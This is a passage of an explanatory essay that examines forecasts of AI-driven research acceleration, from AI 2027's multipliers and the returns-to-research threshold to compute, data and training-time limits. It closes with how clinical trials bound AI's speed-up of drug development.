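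A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies led the forecasters to 24. Both results include the same factor of 2.5, which makes their agreement less reassuring. That factor comes from eight of the forecasters' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Most of the later multipliers also rest on those eight people's answers. Their median estimate was that, because of better research taste alone, a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely with its median researchers. Applying 3.25 twice gives a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the same reasoning suggested a further factor of about 18, which Kokotajlo and Lifland cut to 8 to allow for diminishing returns.

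### What the intervals do to the answer

Any error in the human-only years changes the calendar time by the same proportion. With the multipliers fixed, a range of 2.3 to 380 human-only years becomes 13 days to six years of calendar time. (The forecast gives the upper end as 56 years, probably a misplaced decimal point, since its dates for this milestone run only to 2034.) The calendar time for the last stage ranges from a day and a half to about 1,700 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million human-only years used for that upper end are probably too many, but point out that progress on fixed hardware could slow down dramatically.

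The ranges are this wide because the method compounds one guess. The guess is that the step from the median researcher to the best takes between one and 25 years, a 25-fold range. The extrapolation squares the growth in total research, which widens the range to about 165-fold for the next stage. The last stage then raises that growth to an uncertain power.

Even these ranges are too narrow because the simulation treats the multipliers as known, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. Their survey-based estimate of the multiplier for the superhuman researcher had a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the multiplier still grows tenfold during the stage, the same 19 years take 11 months starting from 8 and less than three weeks starting from 139.

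The human-only estimates seem hard to narrow much. Economists who study chips can count the researchers behind each past doubling of density, but no one has ever turned a superhuman AI researcher into a superintelligent one, so no forecaster has a record of getting such cases right. Lifland told AXRP that this is the method's biggest weakness, and that even knowing how to ask people about human-only years is hard.

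Asking other forecasters helps a little. Three professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch thought that people alone would need 11.5 years for a stage that Kokotajlo and Lifland thought would take 19. But they expected the stage to take one calendar year with AI, rather than 0.3. Their figures imply an average multiplier of about 12, compared with 64 in the original forecast, so the two forecasts differed by a larger factor on the multiplier than on the calendar time.

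The division also has a conceptual problem, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilization never could have made. For such a discovery, the human-only time and the multiplier are both infinite, while the calendar time may be a few weeks. They admit that they aren't sure how to handle this. The division makes most sense for the first stage, where we can at least imagine people finishing the work in a few years, and less sense the further the AI gets from anything people could build.

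### Objections and replies

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post on the scenario, explains that for superintelligence to arrive this fast, AI has to accelerate its own development enormously. The post uses a final multiplier of 2,500, above the forecast's 2,000, and lists four gains that could together produce it, each of which would be a remarkable achievement on its own: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, eliminating the bugs that ruin half of them, and a 25-fold saving in computing power.

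Getting started is also difficult, because people have to build the superhuman coder mostly without such help. Software engineers spend much of their time on things other than code. Second Thoughts argues that even if AI made them five times as productive, progress would speed up by much less than five times, since it also depends on computing power and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this argument by pointing out that if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, an AI that picks much better experiments can still more than double the rate of progress. That is correct, but it supports the multipliers of 25 and 250 better than the multiplier of 5. A superhuman coder doesn't need better research taste than people have, and the estimate of 5 leaves out any help it might give with choosing experiments.

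Another objection is that AI may be very good at some tasks and poor at others. Lifland replied that large coding projects require judgement, such as noticing when an approach isn't working, and that AI will carry this skill over to other work. Second Thoughts is not convinced that this can happen entirely inside a laboratory. Waymo's self-driving cars needed years on real roads, where the company learned, for example, that its cars honked at one another all night in a crowded parking lot. The objection matters most for the last stage of the forecast, going from AI research to every other cognitive task. The forecast assumes that this stage requires only about half as large an advance as the one that separates the two kinds of AI researcher. A multiplier of 250 for software research won't shorten the time it takes to learn to run a business if that requires a year of running one.

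Second Thoughts adds that complicated projects nearly always take longer than planned. Kokotajlo responded that this is just the planning fallacy, which is true, but the delays still happen.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and involves high levels of uncertainty. They still consider such judgment necessary because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

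### The AI Futures Model

The same month, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the staged division with a continuous simulation in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Human-only years are no longer an input. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. What it learns improves its software, which gives the AI better taste, and the cycle repeats. The simulation also lets hardware grow.

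This is an improvement, because some of the new inputs can be estimated from past data. The modellers use past AI progress to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. To estimate how fast research taste will improve, they look at how quickly AI passed through the range of human ability in other tasks. But that second estimate still relies on an analogy, and Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone has publicly studied how AI's research taste itself improves.

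The new model predicts slower progress from superhuman coder to superintelligence than the old forecast did. In the old forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improved. The new model puts the chance that this stage takes no longer than the old median of about a year at 38%. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland personally estimated a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence in less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three, starting from a somewhat weaker milestone called the automated coder.

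It also moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, with both models at their median settings. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. Part of that change corrected an error in the companion forecast for the coder's arrival, which had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find. The staged division did not contain this error.

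METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a different weakness. The new forecasting model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) showed that one setting, for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternative methods, based on AI's uplift to programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The modellers found this encouraging but conceded that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choice of settings. They also added the time it takes to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software,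 which slowed the forecasts down again.

### The dates as of December 2026

The takeoff forecast starts in March 2027, so none of its dates has arrived yet. Only the run-up can be compared with events, and the results of that comparison have changed repeatedly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

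Their forecasts moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much larger revision on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They used a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If the estimate is right, they calculate, AI is speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted it would five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

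METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so one uncertain measurement has changed these forecasts a lot. The milestone has also become easier. In the 2025 forecast, a superhuman AI researcher had to be 30 times as fast as the best human and run in 30 times the numbers. The later definition requires only that AI can replace the company's human researchers. An AI that just meets it would presumably speed up research by less than 25 times. If the multiplier were 10 and rose to 100 over the next stage, the 19 human-only years would take about nine months instead of 3.6 months.

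## When AI research speeds itself up

The multipliers in *AI 2027* rise from 5 to 2,000 because each AI helps to build a better one, which then does research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, concluding that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote this and object to "unquestionably". Better AI does more research, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make, so progress accelerates only if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mostly on surveys and intuition to judge how fast the multiplier would rise, while economists have tried to work it out from the idea production function.

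### The threshold at r = 1

The exponent for growing difficulty, β, dropped out of MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, but it matters again once research effort depends on what the research achieves. Suppose AI does all the AI research at a company with a fixed stock of hardware, and let A stand for the quality of the company's software. If software that is twice as good lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, research effort is proportional to A, and the idea production function becomes

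(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. As A grows, the growth rate on the left rises if λ is greater than β. That is the same as saying that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

An r of 2 means that doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as good. The company then has four times as many AI researchers, who need less time to double the research again. If r is 0.5, the same doubling of research improves software by only 41%, and the workforce grows too slowly to double the research again in the same time. The table shows the results if λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months.

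| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 19% longer | 9 years | about a sixth of the starting pace |
| 1 | the same | 3 years 9 months | the starting pace |
| 1.5 | 16% shorter | just under 2 years | nearly six times the starting pace |

Progress never stops in the top row, but the gains from automation fade. In the bottom row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that software would become infinitely good after 28 months under the equation. Computing has physical limits that rule this out, so r must eventually fall below 1, and nobody knows how much better software could get before then.

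Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where the equation reaches infinity. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more modest case where progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people or hardware. Other researchers use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven speed-up that fits years of progress into months.

### Ten times the pace in 17 months

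Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, uses estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all AI research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

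Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double training efficiency, all 8.5 take 17 months.

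This result depends on several assumptions besides full automation. Research effort must rise in proportion to software quality, r must stay constant while software improves more than 300-fold, and nothing else, such as a shortage of hardware or data, may hold research back. But the estimate is too cautious in assuming that progress starts at today's pace, with no immediate gain from switching to AI researchers. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models. They divided the ten trillion tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model uses to do a day's worth of human research.

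A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually find that added researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 30 months instead of 17. That is still fast, and the condition for acceleration doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of λ to β.

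The uncertainty about r is more serious. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in each subfield, which raises the same problem as counting who works on computer chess. Hardware also grew rapidly at the same time, so some of the progress they credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimate of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimate too low.

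It's also unclear what "twice as good" means for software. If an improvement halves the cost of running a model, the company can run twice as many copies. If it makes the model smarter, someone has to decide how many extra copies the improvement is worth, and Chan and colleagues concede that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models the two effects separately. Efficiency increases the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, while capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks in this model depend on one another, running more copies can't make up for the tasks AI can't do.

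Chan and colleagues write that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce of AI researchers would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Seven decades may even be too short, since US research effort has grown only about 20-fold since the 1930s by Bloom and colleagues' measure. The figure for AI is less certain because it comes from Epoch AI's wide range for falling prices, ninefold to 900-fold a year. At those rates, 100-fold growth would take between eight months and two years. At the threefold a year that *The Price of Progress* attributed to better algorithms alone, it would take about four years.

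### A condition with three parts

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. In their version A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Higher efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort speeds up discovery. Each link in this chain has its own elasticity. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

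r × ε × κ > 1

where r is again the return to research, ε is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and κ is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

To see why, suppose that A rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by ε × κ percent, which raises the rate of discovery by λ × ε × κ percent. The larger stock of technology changes that rate by a further 1−β percent. A's percentage growth rate rises only if the rate of discovery rises by more than 1%, so λ × ε × κ + 1 − β must be greater than 1. Subtracting 1, adding β and dividing by β gives the condition above. If research effort rose in exact proportion to A, ε × κ would equal 1, and the condition would simply be that r is greater than 1.

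Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first of these quantities with the shortcut that economists use for other technologies, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_R. It works because g_A itself changes at a percentage rate of

λ × g_R − β × g_A

On a balanced growth path, where inputs and outputs grow at steady rates, g_A doesn't change and this expression is zero. Rearranging it gives

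g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

The ratio can mislead away from such a path. If research effort suddenly grew tenfold a year instead of threefold while efficiency kept tripling, the ratio would drop from 1 to 0.48 even though r hadn't changed. Something like this may already be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The method therefore works worst once AI starts to change the pace of research, and predictions from past ratios in general have the same problem.

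Research effort also has several inputs, so Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. This works if companies spend efficiently, because an input's share of spending then matches its elasticity. The shares are largely secret, but each year the number of staff at leading companies has roughly doubled or tripled and the supply of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. They settled on threefold annual growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

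### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, tripling the computing power used for training raises the score by about seven points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They define capability as the exponential of the score, which makes κ about 6.5 and makes ε the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point. The condition becomes

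1 × 6.5 × ε > 1

so ε must exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If Anthropic's research effort rose by 15% when it switched from one to the other, its progress would be on the edge of self-sustaining acceleration.

There is hardly any direct evidence on ε, but a rough figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, probably an overestimate. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

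ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the whole period would have taken a nearly twelvefold uplift. And since staff are only part of research effort, even a genuine fourfold uplift would raise the total by less than that.

Still, 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A better test would use only the latest models. If research effort doubled while the index rose by 4.5 points or less, the condition would hold for that period.

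The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
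| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the calibration above) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all software improvements) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the observed 9% is already enough to reach the threshold. So the conclusion that AI companies were still below it depends on which improvements one counts, although the estimate of uplift is generous, which supports the conclusion.

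A loop below the threshold can also speed up research considerably. With ε at 0.087, the product of the three terms is 0.56. Each 1% improvement in software then leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to about 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the workforce and hardware kept growing at their old rates, software would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop and then hold that pace. So METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, even if correct, does not prove that the acceleration can sustain itself.

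### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a company that adds a million AI researchers but no chips has much less hardware for each of them. This shortage could stop AI research from speeding itself up, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments. Extra thinking remains useful if careful design lets researchers learn as much from half as many runs, but they end up waiting for chips if every idea needs a large test.

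*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses AI companies' spending to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the paper examines how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded by using more of it per employee, based on 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of computing power to staff rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

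The first estimate was 2.58, well above 1, but it treats a unit of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the company's best models. Counting instead the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because computing power became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than salaries.

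If the second result is right, even a high r won't produce an explosion. A fixed number of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. It wouldn't matter if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year. But a fixed ratio also implies that the number of full-sized experiments never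 changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong.

Replacing full-sized experiments with small ones helps less than people commonly argue. Researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from much smaller ones, and in Whitfill and Wu's second model, testing ideas at a thousandth of full size gives a company 1,000 times as many experiments, but only as a one-time gain. To avoid the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments, or find improvements that need no experiments. Chan and colleagues consider better prediction plausible, and describe the overall evidence on computing power as mixed.

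### Gains that appear only at large scale

Growing hardware may also have made past software progress look more impressive than it was. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and these gains depended very little on model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) concluded nearly the opposite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

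Researchers trained small language models with and without various inventions of the period and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the inventions they tested improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for the inventions they couldn't test still left the total factor below 100.

Most of the missing progress came from changes that matter more at large scale. The largest was replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a 352-fold advantage. Dividing computing power better between model size and training data gave another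 factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements gave 2.6. Together these make training about 3,400 times as efficient, with the first two changes accounting for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, a company could measure rapid algorithmic progress for years without inventing anything, by training larger models with the same methods and comparing them with an LSTM. Most of that progress would stop when the hardware stopped growing. A forecast of software-only acceleration based on the historical rate would then be far too optimistic.

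The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only the initial training of models, while much recent progress has come from later stages. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale but suggest that the growth of hardware might explain this. Researchers who expect ten times as many chips have little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed number. If the supply stopped growing, AI researchers might turn to such methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but if it is right, past progress is a poor guide to how fast researchers would find those methods.

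### Data and training time

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, but Chan and colleagues cite a projection that it will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. People will also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are correct. AI research suits this approach fairly well because a computer can check whether a change makes training faster. Biology suits it less well because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

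The extent to which data limits the loop depends on what past progress consisted of. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of a training set seems to help only once. But AI may be able to keep designing new problems for other AI to practise on, and companies are only beginning to learn how to do this well.

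Training time also limits the pace. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so a company can't produce a new generation of models every five weeks by training each one from scratch in the same way. It could keep improving an existing model, or use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. For progress at ten times today's pace, a three-month run would have to finish in nine days.

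Having to shorten training runs slows the acceleration less than one might expect. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software quality, so if the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software quality, it now needs six. The same adjustment lengthens the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation to about 23. This assumes that better software can keep shortening training runs, and there is little evidence on how far that can go.

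### Acceleration in the tasks that are easy to check

AI could also become extremely good at improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The condition for acceleration depends only on the narrow ones. The loop could therefore produce exceptional programmers and mathematicians while the cure for the disease remained almost as far away as before.

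Even within AI research, some work is easier to check. An agent can test within minutes whether it has made a piece of code run faster, but testing a new design for a whole model can take a long and expensive training run. If AI improves only the work that is easy to check, progress may come in spurts. As with the biologist whose coding took no time, the remaining work limits the gain. If half of a company's computing work comes to need almost no computing power, its efficiency only doubles, and the gains then stop until AI can improve the other half.

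A METR experiment from July 2026 provides some evidence of this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns to spending on it diminished much more slowly. Chan and colleagues also mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

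These are weaknesses of particular models, and models are improving quickly. Narrow progress could also become broad progress. An AI working only to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce. But we can't predict this from r, because researchers estimate r from the efficiency of AI software, not from what the software can do in a hospital or a factory.

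### What the simulations add

Davidson and Houlden included several of these limits in their simulation for Forethought. The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds hardware fixed after that. They ran it many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and found about a 60% chance of three years of overall AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years happening in one. They attribute half of overall progress to growing hardware, so with hardware fixed, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

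Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it because better training makes models smarter as well as cheaper. They then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after initial training. Next they lowered it to 3 because the hardware for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past gains had depended on larger scale, and to 1.2 because easy improvements would run out before full automation. Without the doubling, the same steps end at about 0.6, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. They base the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and call such assumptions speculative.

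Acceleration is also much weaker in Forethought's forecast, where each doubling of software quality makes progress 3.5% faster at median settings, compared with 31% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Most of the speed in Forethought's forecast comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which Davidson and Houlden put at between twofold and 32-fold, with a median of eightfold. Chan and colleagues leave this jump out and get a tenfold pace from feedback alone. Although the two forecasts look similar, Chan and colleagues' would lose its acceleration if r turned out to be below 1, while Forethought's would still have a burst of progress, but a shorter one.

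Forethought's simulation also includes a ceiling on how good software can get, between six and 16 factors of ten above its starting level. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress then begins to slow. Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how much better than a brain a learning system could be. They describe the ceiling as a massive remaining uncertainty.

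Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the assumption of fixed hardware. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a growing economy pays for more research. They find that the combined feedback can overcome diminishing returns, even when hard-to-automate tasks slow progress, if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. That is impossible, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until it met some limit the model leaves out.

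The simulation shows why a weak software loop doesn't rule out acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended condition, the strengths of the loops add up. If software contributes 0.56, the economic loops need to supply only another 0.44 or so. But those loops work through chip factories, power plants and investment, so the acceleration would play out over years. A company can install better software on its existing chips almost immediately, but it has to wait for new chips.

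## Steps that more intelligence cannot hurry

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for many things, including chip factories. Cells divide at their own rate, and patients take months to get better or worse. A thousandfold increase in thinking therefore speeds up a project a thousandfold only if the project is almost entirely thinking.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly on several processors at once. If p is the share of the original time that gets sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job as

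S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 0.5 and s is 100, the job takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of its old time, so it goes 1.98 times as fast. Increasing s to a million still leaves S just under 2. The example of the biologist who wrote code ten times faster has p = 0.5 and s = 10, so S is about 1.8.

S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s gets. If thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, a project becomes at least 500 times as fast only if everything other than thinking took up no more than about 0.1% of the original time.

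### Proofs, colliders and reactors

A mathematical proof can meet that condition. Ten years of thought would take less than four days at a thousand times the speed, and a computer can check the proof if it is written in a formal language.

Theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, switched it on in 2008 and announced the particle's discovery in 2012. Faster theorists would have done little to shorten the 18 years from approval to discovery, though better engineers might have shortened them.

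Fusion shows why p is hard to estimate. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Under the schedule its managers proposed in 2024, it will not run on its full fuel mix until 2039. Part of the delay came from defective components and from dividing the manufacturing among the partners. Superintelligent planners might have avoided both. So p should include both the time people spend thinking and the delays that better thinking would prevent, and nobody knows how long those delays are until someone plans the project better.

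### One medicine on both timelines

Medicine lies between these extremes, and the lengths of its stages are well documented. In the discovery stage, researchers choose a target in the body, usually a protein, and find a molecule that acts on it. In the preclinical stage, they test the molecule in cells and animals. Phase I trials then check safety and dose in a small group of people, and Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

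Discovery takes 4.5 years on average and preclinical work one year, according to figures cited by Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. For the later stages, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages from 2011 to 2020 of 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for approval. Together that makes 16 years. (The figures come from two datasets, and the older one on its own gives about 14.)

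The table shows what happens to the 16 years as more of the stages get faster.

| What changes | Years from discovery to approval | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0 | 1 |
| Discovery becomes 100 times as fast | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Trials also become three years shorter | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Approval also takes only one month | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Discovery 100 times as fast; trials and approval take seven months, as for Covid-19 vaccines | 1.6 | 10 |

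The three-year saving comes from existing practice. Under accelerated approval, US regulators accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before a trial has shown that patients live longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs on this route, particularly those for rare diseases, tend to finish their trials about three years sooner. Many diseases have no early sign that regulators would trust, so this saving isn't available to every drug. The one-month approval is an assumption.

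Only the last row reaches the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Covid-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation, while vaccines approved in the five years before had typically taken more than nine years. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for factories before the trial results were known. Other drug developers could do the same if someone paid for it. But the trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus, and trials of drugs for slow diseases don't have that advantage.

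Suppose that, of the 50 years until the cure, the first 34 go into understanding the disease and the last 16 into developing the medicine. If AI did the first 34 years of work and the discovery stage of development 100 times as fast, the cure would still take about 12 years, all but five months of it for preclinical work, trials and approval. The multiplier would be about 4, and even that is too high, because understanding a disease also takes experiments.

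The 16-year timeline is for a drug that succeeds, but Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a success rate of 12.8% across the three trial phases. A drug that fails at the end of Phase II does so almost seven years after preclinical work began. Two such failures in a row would add nearly 14 years to the timeline, so choosing better drugs could save more time than finding them faster.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

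As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Several have reached late-stage trials, and those trials are about as long as the ones for other drugs.

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Generative AI identified its target and designed its molecule. In an early Phase II trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in Phase III. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry.

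The treatment itself takes only one of those three years. Finding patients, at roughly 13 a month, presumably takes most of the other two. AI might shorten the search by going through medical records or persuading more hospitals to take part, but the treatment would still take a year.

GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI, has a similar schedule. Its Phase III trials began in January 2026, and the registry lists main results as expected between late 2028 and early 2029.

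Zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis, is the candidate closest to approval, with a US decision due in early 2027. In its main trials, around 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. It also beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020, so it will have taken about seven years from molecule to decision, compared with the average of 11.5 in the table. It would be a mistake to credit AI with the difference, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". A drug that reaches the regulator before its competitors is also likely to have been faster than average.

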